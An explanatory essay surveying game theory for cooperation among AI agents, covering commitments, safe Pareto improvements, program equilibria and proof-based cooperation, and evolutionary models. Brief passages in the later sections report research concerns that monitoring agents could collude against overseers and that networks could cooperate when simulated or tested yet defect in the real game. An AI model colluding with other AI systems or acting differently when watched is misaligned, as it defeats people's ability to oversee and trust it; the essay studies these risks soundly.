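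Threats can be credible even without such a device. In experiments, people usually reject very unfair offers, even though this leaves them with nothing. Clifton suggests that AI systems with people in the loop, or with humanlike habits acquired in training, might also make similar choices that leave them worse off.

A more careful commitment is to carry out a threat only if the other side refuses a stated split. An agent would prefer this commitment if the split gave it more than it expected from the original game. Clifton acknowledges that the scheme is brittle because it fails if the two agents name different splits.

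### What software could remove or worsen

Software agents may be able to prove things that states can only assert. If A can prove its strength, B can offer 70 to a strong A and 40 to an ordinary one. They then never fight, and B's average rises from 60 − 70q to 60 − 30q. B would have to offer a strong A slightly more than 70, because A can get 70 by fighting and would otherwise have no reason to prove its strength.

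But evidence of strength can also be used against the agent that provides it. Suppose the proof reveals A's plans, and an opponent who has seen them can cut a strong A's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.7. Fighting would then be worth only 50 to A, and B could offer only 50, so A doesn't disclose. If agents can make binding commitments, a possible solution is conditional disclosure, where an agent reveals information only if the recipient is bound to use it in an agreed way. Suppose B commits in advance to offering 75 to an A that proves its strength and 40 to any other. A strong A gains 5 by disclosing, and B gets 25 instead of the −10 it would get from fighting. When q is ¼, B averages 51.25, compared with 42.5 without disclosure.

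An agent can't always prove its strength by revealing its code, because that strength may lie in its hardware or in its owner's money and patience. Clifton thinks the costs of conflict will often be private too. He also cites Fey and Ramsay's result that when both sides' strength is private but their costs are known, a peaceful settlement exists only if fighting is costly enough. This is because the settlement has to satisfy the strongest possible version of each side.

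Binding commitments would solve the problem of shifting power and make lotteries enforceable, but they would also make threats more credible. As Clifton points out, courts enforce contracts but typically don't let someone who makes a threat arrange to be jailed for not carrying it out. A platform that executed any commitment its users wrote would enforce threats as well as contracts. Transparency can also help or harm, since the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that readable decision procedures may make aggressive commitments more attractive, but also allow agents to verify cooperative ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists transparency, credibility and coerciveness among the properties worth measuring, without calling any of them desirable in itself. The ability to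 disclose strength seems safer to develop first, because a general ability to commit helps extortioners as much as anyone. Clifton raises the same worry about research on credible commitment, including his own agenda.

### Safe Pareto improvements

To agree on a fixed deal in place of a game, players need similar expectations about how the game would turn out. In Chicken, each driver may expect the other to swerve, and so expect a payoff of 4. The two payoffs never total more than 6, so no deal can give both drivers what they expect. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes to a game that players can accept even if their expectations differ. A safe Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every player at least as well off as in the original game, however they would have played it, and sometimes leaves a player better off.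 In their model, principals have delegates play the game for them. By default, each delegate pursues its principal's true payoffs, but the principals can jointly instruct the delegates to use only certain actions and to value the outcomes differently.

Suppose two companies send robot boats to a disputed fishing ground. Each boat can go armed or unarmed, and can press on or turn back.

| What the boats do | Both armed | Both unarmed |
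|---|---|---|
| Both turn back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| One turns back, one presses on | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Both press on | 1, 1 | 2.5, 2.5 |

If an armed boat meets an unarmed one, the armed boat gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each unarmed action is therefore worse than its armed counterpart whatever the other boat does, so by default both boats go armed and play Chicken. The companies can instead agree to send unarmed boats programmed to choose as if a collision were still worth 1. The boats face the same decision as before, so they should make the same choices. If the armed boats would have collided, each company now gets 2.5 instead of 1, and otherwise nothing changes.

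The false payoffs are essential because, with the true unarmed payoffs, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both boats would press on and earn 2.5, less than the 3 they would have earned if both had been armed and turned back.

Surrogate goals, which Clifton describes, apply a similar idea to threats. A target adopts an additional goal that it doesn't really value and that is slightly easier to threaten. If the change is credible, a threatener will threaten the surrogate goal instead, and carrying out the threat will do no real harm. The target must choose a surrogate that attracts few additional threats.

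The guarantee depends on agents ignoring strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. It also depends on agents playing two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Neither assumption requires anyone to estimate how likely each outcome is. Both are plausible for careful payoff maximisers. They are less plausible for current language models, whose behaviour depends heavily on framing unrelated to a game's structure, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation.

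The companies must also be able to check each other's boats, because a company that secretly armed its boat would get 5. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, object that verifying altered payoffs requires a close view of how a delegate makes decisions, which is unattainable when the people with a stake in the game make the decisions themselves. They propose token games instead. The players promise which actions they will take for each combination of tokens, then choose among the tokens, which mean nothing in themselves. Anyone can check afterwards whether the players kept their promise.

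Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between players. In their example, a version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5 and the other gets 1. Both get 3 if both swerve and −9 if they crash. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first 8 and the second 0, but it never would because swerving is better for it. The token game uses this option to turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5, so 5, 3, 1 and −9 become 5, 4, 3 and −2. For instance, if both choose the token for swerving, the second driver concedes and the first pays it 4, leaving each with 4. No payoff falls, and the incentives stay the same.

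How often such improvements exist depends on what the players can commit to. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs. Changing the instructions to delegates offered an improvement in 6.4 per cent of the games, tokens alone in 9 per cent, and tokens with payments in 46 per cent, although only one player could gain in most of that 46 per cent. Random games are a poor guide to real disputes, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the percentages.

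Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. With altered instructions, the players wanted different improvements in about 3 per cent of the games that had an improvement, compared with 18 per cent for tokens with payments. This disagreement brings back the bargaining problem in a milder form, because players who fail to agree play the game they would have played anyway.

Payments between the drivers don't help in the Chicken game used earlier, because every outcome except a crash already totals 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outside bettor. The drivers play the game with tokens while always swerving on the road, then pay each other whatever the tokens require. If the tokens indicate a crash, each driver keeps only 1, and the remaining 4 goes to the bettor. A bettor who expects this a quarter of the time would pay up to 1 in advance for the claim to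 that 4. If the bettor pays 1 and the drivers split it evenly, each gets 0.5 more than in the original game at every outcome, and no car is damaged. The bettor must have no influence over the tokens, and the drivers mustn't learn the price before they choose, because they could infer something from it about how the bettor expects them to play.

The approach can also help someone choosing rules for others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows how to infer that one game will turn out better than another without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach.

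*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to programs that renegotiate. Each program has a default action, and if the defaults would together lead to an inefficient outcome such as a crash, both programs switch to something better. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) show that if all players can credibly reveal their defaults and jointly commit to act on them, a safe improvement exists whenever an inefficient outcome remains after dominated actions have been removed. As with the boats, each player must choose its default as though the crash could still happen, and the other side must be able to verify this, which is easier if the programs can read each other's code.

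## Agents that can read each other's code

Safe Pareto improvements depend on each side being able to verify how the other would choose. Agents that are programs can do this by reading each other's code before they act. Mutual cooperation can then become an equilibrium in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the agents play only once and the actions and payoffs stay the same. Nobody has to collect payments or act as a mediator, but something must guarantee that each agent runs the code it shows.

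### Cooperating with an exact copy

A program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) applies this idea of John von Neumann's to games. Two programmers each submit a program that can read the text of both programs, and each program's output is its programmer's move in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the programmers choose which programs to submit.

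Suppose both programmers submit the same program, which cooperates if the two submitted texts are identical and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each programmer gets 3. If one programmer submits any other text, the other program defects and that programmer gets at most 2, so neither gains by changing programs. The threat to defect is credible because neither programmer can revise their program after seeing the other's.

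Tennenholtz also proves a folk theorem for programs. In a game played once, a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could reach by randomising independently, as long as each gets at least its reservation value. In the proof, all players submit the same text, which assigns a strategy to each player and a punishment to each possible deviator. As in a repeated game, the outcome can be unfair, and two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

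The copy-checking program's weakness is that it compares text, not behaviour. Lionel Levine points out in *Math for AI safety* (2026) that it won't cooperate with a program that works identically but is formatted differently or written in another programming language. Two companies that had the same idea independently would probably write different code, so their programs would defect against each other.

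### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) propose FairBot, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. A proof here is a text in which every line is an axiom of arithmetic or follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a program can check it. Proofs in arithmetic can be about programs because any program can be encoded as a number.

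As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is less obvious, because to prove that the second will cooperate, the first seems to need a proof that the second will find a proof about the first, and so on without end. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science students and faculty, and around 95 per cent wrongly guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

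The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. A system can therefore prove such a conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway, although one might expect a reliable system to be able to prove it for any statement, even a false one.

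Let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose C has a proof. Each FairBot will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate. So if C has a proof, C is true.
2. Step 1 relies only on the code of the two programs, so the proof system can reproduce it. The system therefore proves that if C has a proof, C is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves C.
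4. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Neither FairBot has to retrace the other's search, so the regress never starts. The self-reference is inside the proof of Löb's theorem, which Critch and colleagues outline. The proof uses a sentence, Ψ, which states that if Ψ has a proof, then C is true, meaning both programs cooperate. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then also prove that Ψ has a proof, and combining this with Ψ gives a proof of C. By step 1, C is then true. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is what Ψ states. This reasoning is itself a proof of Ψ, so both programs cooperate.

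### Proofs of limited length

If no proof exists, FairBot searches forever. Critch and colleagues therefore study DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which defects if it has tried every text of up to k characters without finding a proof. They use a bounded version of Löb's theorem to show that two DUPOCs cooperate if k is large enough. Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every large k, a certain statement about k is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement for every k above some threshold. Levine lists the size of this threshold as an open problem.

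Trying texts in alphabetical order would take impossibly long, but the theorem doesn't depend on the order. Critch and colleagues note that two DUPOCs would finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the known proof of their cooperation first. This shortcut helps only against opponents the designers anticipated.

CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", cooperates by default and defects only after proving that its opponent will defect, so it never exploits a cooperator. Yet two CUPODs with a large k both defect. A short proof that they will defect would make them defect, so by the bounded theorem such a proof exists, and both find it. The same reasoning leads two DUPOCs to cooperate, because they respond to a proof of cooperation by cooperating. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt policies more like DUPOC's. This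 is only an analogy, since institutions don't search for formal proofs.

DUPOC can also cooperate with programs unlike itself. One example is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. The bounded theorem shows that such programs cooperate with each other and with DUPOC. However, when an opponent's code is too tangled to yield a proof of cooperation within k characters, DUPOC defects, even if the opponent would have cooperated.

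Programs can also cooperate without being certain of the opponent's move. In another version, a program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. When two such programs play each other, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95.

### Simulating the opponent

A program could instead run its opponent's code and copy the result. If both programs did this, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever act. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed that each program should, with a small probability ε, cooperate without running a simulation. Each level of simulation then has a chance ε of being the last, so with ε = 0.05 the chain has 20 levels on average. The last level cooperates and every level above copies it, so two such programs always cooperate.

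To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose one programmer switches to a program that cooperates with probability p. The simulating program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With the standard payoffs, an agent's average payoff is 2, plus twice the probability that its partner cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates itself. The new program therefore earns

2 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)p] − p = 2 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

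If ε is below ½, this payoff rises with p, so the programmer does best by always cooperating, which earns 3. The condition matches the one for tit for tat in the repeated game, with 1 − ε in place of the discount factor. In both cases an agent copies its partner's move, either from the previous round or from the next level of simulation.

A simulating program isn't completely safe from exploitation. At ε = 0.05, a program that always defects earns 2.1 against it, while the simulating program earns 1.95. According to Levine, supporters of simulation consider it more robust and easier to understand than proof search. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, work out which equilibria simulating programs can support. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that a simulating program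 and a proof-based one can cooperate in equilibrium, so programmers don't all have to choose the same method.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues set an exercise, marked as easy, about a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Their answer was that the program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that for large k the program defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. A proof that the program defects would therefore also prove, for any opponent, that the program's cooperation implies the opponent's defection, and finding that proof makes the program defect.

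Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. The checker would reject a faulty proof whoever wrote it, so readers mainly need to check that ten basic definitions express the intended concepts.

The work also resolves a conjecture by Critch and colleagues that when DUPOC plays against CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Each program looks like the other with the two actions swapped, which suggests that they take opposite actions, and DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates because no opponent can exploit it. This argument was incomplete because a proof system might treat the symbols for the two actions differently, so that a proof about one action had no equally short counterpart about the other. Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system in which swapping the symbols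 turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. The conjecture holds for every k in that system, but they haven't shown that it holds in others.

### Agents that see only part of each other

Real agents may know much less about each other than their full code. In a model that Oesterheld and others proposed in 2023, each program sees only a single number measuring how similar the two programs are. Suppose both agents cooperate if the number is high enough and defect otherwise. If one switches to a program that always defects, and the measure reveals the change with probability d, the defector earns 4(1 − d) + 2d = 4 − 2d on average. If d is at least ½, this is no better than the 3 it gets from cooperating. Similarity can therefore sustain cooperation without anyone understanding the code. But the measure has to detect even small differences that affect the decision, because changing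 a single line can turn a cooperator into a defector.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes whichever action the first player chooses, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, however much the players see. Information about a program supports cooperation only if it reveals something about what the program will do.

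Agents assigned to check each other's work could use the same kind of cooperation to collude against their overseers, so Duclaux and colleagues treat transparency as something a designer can control. In their model, a program receives a probability for each opponent it might be facing. It works out which of these candidates it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their total probability is at least α, its level of caution. Transparency ranges from 0, where the program learns nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it knows exactly which program it faces. Duclaux and colleagues tested eight programs.

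| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent would do against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent would do against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its partner |
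| DUPOC | Cooperates only if it proves that the opponent will cooperate |
| CUPOD | Defects only if it proves that the opponent will defect |

The payoffs were T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. With full transparency, some equilibria had complete cooperation, one had partial cooperation and others had none. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players chose DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated replicator dynamics, in which a program becomes more common when it earns more than the average. They started 1,000 populations from random mixtures of the programs, and all of them ended in full cooperation.

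With partial transparency, cooperation emerged abruptly as transparency increased. At a caution level of 0.8, and with signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency. The threshold was only 0.14 at a caution level of 0.5, while programs that required certainty cooperated only with full transparency. Signals based on code similarity gave different thresholds but the same pattern. More transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that populations reached, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency in which populations cycled without settling.

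The sharp threshold is less certain than the broader finding because it depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. For example, DBot cooperates with DUPOC because DUPOC would search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and fail to find one. To predict DBot's cooperation, DUPOC needs a proof that its own search of k characters would fail, and nobody knows whether that proof fits within k characters. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that it doesn't. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but cooperation also appeared and disappeared at lower levels of transparency. With full transparency, 95.9 per cent of populations reached full cooperation, compared with all of them under the original assumption.

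The choice of programs mattered too. Adding two that cooperate with everyone except one specific opponent lowered the share to 97.5 per cent under the original assumption. The tests used one set of payoffs, and each program had a complete list of possible opponents, which an agent that meets strangers does not have.

### Whether neural networks can be transparent

A neural network's code consists largely of weights, which are numbers adjusted by training. An agent could share all its weights without making its behaviour predictable. Levine notes that even the engineers who design current AI systems can often follow the systems' reasoning only by reading the text they produce as they work, and newer systems can increasingly reason without such text. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research into how networks work internally will help extend their work on short programs to large language models.

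Critch and colleagues argue that the results can apply to agents that don't use formal logic, but the agents must be able to represent programs, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they require. Critch and colleagues see these abilities as part of general intelligence, so they think the results may extend to highly capable learned agents. That seems plausible for the self-fulfilling part of the argument. The guarantee against exploitation is harder to extend, because it requires every conclusion an agent draws about its opponent to be true, and learned systems make mistakes.

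Simulation is easier, since an agent can run a copy of another network without understanding it. But a network that can tell a simulation from the real game could cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues raise the same concern about AI systems that recognise when someone is testing them.

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, model agents that learn by small adjustments, as neural networks do. Each agent adjusts one number, its parameter, and a higher value makes it more likely to cooperate. Its behaviour also depends on its partner's parameter, γ times as strongly as on its own. Near the point where both cooperate half the time, a small increase in an agent's parameter raises its own probability of cooperating slightly, and its partner's by γ times as much. With the standard payoffs, the agent gains 2γ − 1 per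 unit increase in its own probability of cooperating. Selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation if γ is above ½ and towards defection if it is below.

This calculation takes γ as given, so an agent can't choose to ignore its partner. Selfish learning can use existing transparency but may not produce it. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn how strongly to respond, those that started with a ratio of 1.5 reached high payoffs, but those that started with no response to either parameter didn't reliably learn to cooperate.

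A network could also delegate the decision to a short program that others can read, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), where language models write the programs. The network's partner would then need to verify only the program, as long as the network couldn't override it.

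## Evolutionary models of populations of agents

Agents in evolutionary models meet at random and copy strategies that earn more, so they don't need to understand the game they are playing, unlike the programmers who submit copy-checkers and proof searchers. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the approach in 1973 to explain why animals in conflict often avoid injuring each other.

In software, copying happens when developers reuse code, prompts or models that worked elsewhere, and when users switch to an agent that does better. It also happens when a company retrains a model on records of its most successful runs, which makes the behaviour in those runs more frequent in the next version. The payoff is whatever the person doing the copying looks at, such as profit or a test score. Unlike in biology, a single update can change thousands of running copies at once, so the relevant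 population size is probably the number of separate decisions about which program to run, not the number of copies running.

### Stable strategies and the replicator equation

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Write π(A, B) for the payoff of strategy A against strategy B. A is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy B, either π(A, A) > π(B, A), or these two are equal and π(A, B) > π(B, B). A rare B player meets almost only A players, so the first condition means that it earns less than they do. If A and B do equally well against A, their few meetings with B players determine which earns more, and the second condition requires that to be A. When everyone plays an evolutionarily stable strategy, the result is always a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria fail the second condition.

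The replicator equation describes how the shares change. If strategy i has share xᵢ and average payoff fᵢ, and the average payoff of the whole population is f̄, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. This growth is proportional to its current share, because a more common strategy has more agents to copy it from. With two strategies, A and B, that earn payoffs f_A and f_B, the share x of A changes at the rate x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B). Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes the speed of the process but not its path. Some simple learning rules follow the same equation on average, with x as the probability that a single agent chooses A.

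Suppose a population contains tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, and each round leads to another with probability 0.9, so a match lasts ten rounds on average.

| Total payoff to | Against tit for tat | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 19 |
| Defector | 22 | 20 |

In a ten-round game, two tit-for-tat players each get 3 in every round. A defector playing against tit for tat gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, while the tit-for-tat player gets 1 in the first round and 2 in each of the others. If x is the share of tit-for-tat players in the population, they earn 30x + 19(1 − x) = 19 + 11x on average, and defectors earn 20 + 2x. The difference is 9x − 1, so tit for tat spreads if its share is above 1/9 and dies out if its share is below that. Each strategy is stable against the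 other, since 30 exceeds 22 and 20 exceeds 19, but the population reaches full cooperation from most starting points.

### Chance in small populations

The replicator equation applies to a population so large that chance has no effect. A single tit-for-tat player among many defectors then dies out, because its share of the population is below the 1/9 threshold. In a finite population, its strategy may spread by chance. In a common model, a randomly chosen agent compares its average payoff with that of another and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other earns and β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 agents ignore payoffs, and at high β they nearly always copy whoever earns more. If no new strategies appear, one strategy eventually takes over the whole population, which biologists call fixation.

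If payoffs made no difference, a single newcomer's strategy would take over a population of N agents with probability 1/N. Selection favours the strategy if its probability of taking over is higher than 1/N. According to the one-third rule, this happens in a large population under weak selection if the strategy would earn more than the established one when a third of the agents use it. Low shares matter more than high ones because every successful strategy has to pass through them, often several times after setbacks. The payoff difference at share x has a weight proportional to 1 − x, and the average share under those weights is ⅓.

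Tit for tat passes easily, because it earns as much as defectors at a share of 1/9, which is below ⅓. At a share of one third, it earns about 22.7 and defectors earn about 20.7. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) uses an exact condition for finite populations under weak selection. By that condition, selection with these payoffs favours tit for tat in any population of four or more.

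With 20 agents and selection strength β = 0.1, a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors takes over with probability 9.4 per cent, against 5 per cent for a newcomer with no advantage. A lone defector among tit-for-tat players takes over about once in 4,300 attempts. But if β is 1, the tit-for-tat player's chance drops to 4.1 per cent, because it needs four copies of itself before it earns more than the defectors, and strong selection usually removes it before then. The one-third rule is therefore of little use for a market in which customers switch quickly to whatever performs best.

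### Axelrod's tournaments and the problem of mistakes

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran his two tournaments around 1980. He invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had every program play every other. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament against 13 other entries and a program that moved at random. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. He received 62, and tit for tat won again. It can't earn more than its partner in any match, so it won by earning fairly well with many partners. When Axelrod then let each program's share of the population grow with its score, tit for tat also became the most common.

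A program's ranking depended on which other programs entered. One that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th in the second because some of the new entries exploited its delay in retaliating.

Mistakes also weaken tit for tat. After a single mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating, and further mistakes can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long match with even rare mistakes, they spend a quarter of the rounds in each of the four possible outcomes.

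Generous tit for tat forgives some defections at random, which ends the chain of retaliation. Against a partner that forgives a defection with probability g, a player that defects gains 1 now but lowers the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by 1 − g. That cooperation is worth 2 to the player, so defecting brings no net gain as long as 0.9 × 2(1 − g) is at least 1, which requires g to be at most 4/9.

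Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 4 or 3 and switches after a 2 or a 1. If one of two such players defects by mistake, it gets 4 and defects again, while its partner gets 1 and switches to defection. Both then get 2, both switch, and cooperation resumes. The strategy also exploits unconditional cooperators, since after an accidental defection it gets 4 and keeps defecting. This prevents unconditional cooperators from spreading and making the population easy for defectors to invade.

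The weakness of win-stay, lose-shift is that it cooperates every other round with a partner that always defects. With the standard payoffs, the defector alternates between 4 and 2, which totals about 30.5 when δ is 0.9. This is slightly more than the 30 that two win-stay, lose-shift players get from each other. The strategy therefore needs a game in which mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than the average of T and P. Tit for tat is better at starting cooperation among defectors, but win-stay, lose-shift can be better at maintaining it.

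### Five rules for the evolution of cooperation

Repeated play is one of five mechanisms for the evolution of cooperation that the biologist Martin Nowak compared in 2006. In his version of the dilemma, a cooperator gives up c units of payoff so that its partner gains b units, and a defector does nothing. Setting c = 1 and b = 2 and adding 2 to every payoff gives the standard payoffs. Without any of the five mechanisms, defectors always earn more than cooperators and take over, even though the population's average payoff falls as defectors spread.

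| Mechanism | Cooperation can evolve if | When b/c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection, with relatedness r | b/c > 1/r | r is above ½ |
| Direct reciprocity, with probability δ of another round | b/c > 1/δ | δ is above ½ |
| Indirect reciprocity, with probability q of knowing a partner's reputation | b/c > 1/q | q is above ½ |
| Network reciprocity, with k neighbours per agent | b/c > k | k is below 2 |
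| Group selection, with m groups of at most n members | b/c > 1 + n/m | n is below m |

Relatedness in biology is the chance that two individuals share a gene by descent. Suppose an agent meets a partner with its own strategy with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A cooperator's chance of receiving help is then higher than a defector's by r, so cooperators do better if rb exceeds c, where b is the recipient's gain and c is the helper's loss. Copies of one program that often deal with each other would meet this condition without any family tie.

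In the model behind the fifth rule, groups grow and split, and each split eliminates another group. Defectors do better than cooperators inside every mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow and split faster.

The conditions for direct and indirect reciprocity are weaker than the other three because they guarantee only that cooperation can persist once it is common. With the standard payoffs, the one-third rule favours a single tit-for-tat player among defectors only if δ is above ¾.

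On a network, agents interact only with their neighbours, so cooperators can form clusters and mainly help each other. Cooperators at the edge of a cluster also help defectors, and they help more of them when each agent has more neighbours. Selection favours cooperation if b/c > k, where b is the benefit to the agent helped, c is the payoff the helper gives up, and k is the number of neighbours per agent. This rule holds under weak selection in large networks with few links per agent, and only if an agent first drops out at random and its neighbours then compete to fill the place. If an agent instead compares itself with its neighbours and can keep its own strategy, the condition tightens to b/c > k + 2. If a successful agent reproduces first and its copy replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, however large the benefit, because the agents a cooperator helps are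 its direct rivals for the next chance to reproduce.

These differences would matter for software agents. A firm that retires a failing agent and copies one from a business partner resembles the first case, while a vendor that uses its profits to push rivals out of neighbouring accounts is closer to the last.

### Extortion and generosity

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can enforce a fixed linear relation between the two long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. A simple strategy can therefore force an unfair split, which most researchers had assumed was impossible. Press and Dyson call these strategies zero-determinant because the player makes a determinant in the proof equal to zero.

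An example shows how this works without determinants. Suppose X cooperates with probability 5/7 if Y cooperated in the last round, and defects if Y defected. In the table, each player's surplus is its payoff minus 2, the payoff from mutual defection.

| Last round | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's surplus − 3 × Y's surplus | Change in X's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2/7 (from 1 to 5/7) |
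| X cooperates, Y defects | −1 | 2 | −7 | −1 (from 1 to 0) |
| X defects, Y cooperates | 2 | −1 | 5 | +5/7 (from 0 to 5/7) |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each number in the last column is one seventh of the number to its left. Over a long match, the changes in the last column must average zero, because X's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The column to its left must then average zero too, so X's average surplus is three times Y's.

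If Y always cooperates, X gets about 3.29 per round and Y about 2.43. If Y always defects, both get 2. Y therefore maximises its own payoff by cooperating fully, which benefits X even more. Press and Dyson simulated opponents that made small changes to raise their own payoffs, using T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 and an extortion factor of 5. In every run the opponent reached its largest possible payoff, 1.59, while the extortioner got 3.94. A longer memory doesn't help the victim. It can resist only by refusing to cooperate, which lowers its own payoff and helps only if the extortioner then changes its strategy, so resistance is useless against an extortioner that can't change.

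In an evolving population, extortioners also meet each other. Each would need a surplus three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so they get 2 each. An unconditional cooperator that arrives among them gets 2.43 and spreads. Extortioners do no better against tit-for-tat players, who enforce equal payoffs. Both surpluses must again be zero, while tit-for-tat players get 3 from one another. Earlier studies had found that extortion succeeds only in very small populations. Stewart and Plotkin prove that in any population of more than two agents, selection favours some generous strategy as a replacement for any zero-determinant strategy that doesn't settle into full cooperation with its own kind.

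Under mutual cooperation, each player gets a payoff of 3. If cooperation breaks down, a player using a generous zero-determinant strategy ensures that the opponent's shortfall from 3 is a fixed fraction χ of the player's own shortfall. For example, a tit-for-tat player that forgives one defection in 11 enforces χ = ¾. Against a permanent defector, it gets about 1.91 and the defector gets about 2.18, so their shortfalls are about 1.09 and 0.82.

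A generous strategy accepts less than its partner whenever their payoffs differ, but it can still resist replacement because a newcomer has to beat the average in a population where most pairs get 3 each. If an established player falls short of 3 by L in a match with a newcomer, the newcomer falls short by χL. Stewart and Plotkin show that selection cannot favour the replacement of a generous strategy in a population of N players if χ is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1), which is close to ½ when N is large. The hardest newcomer to resist cooperates fully with its own copies. Under the one-third rule, it spreads if L is larger than 2χL, that is, if χ is below ½. With the standard payoffs, tit for tat can forgive up to one defection in five and still meet the large-population condition.

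The proof assumes weak selection but covers opponents with any length of memory. In simulations, populations of 100 agents that started with extortionate strategies moved to generous ones. When new strategies could be any rule based on the last round, populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as expected by chance. An opponent that does equally well can still replace a generous strategy by luck.

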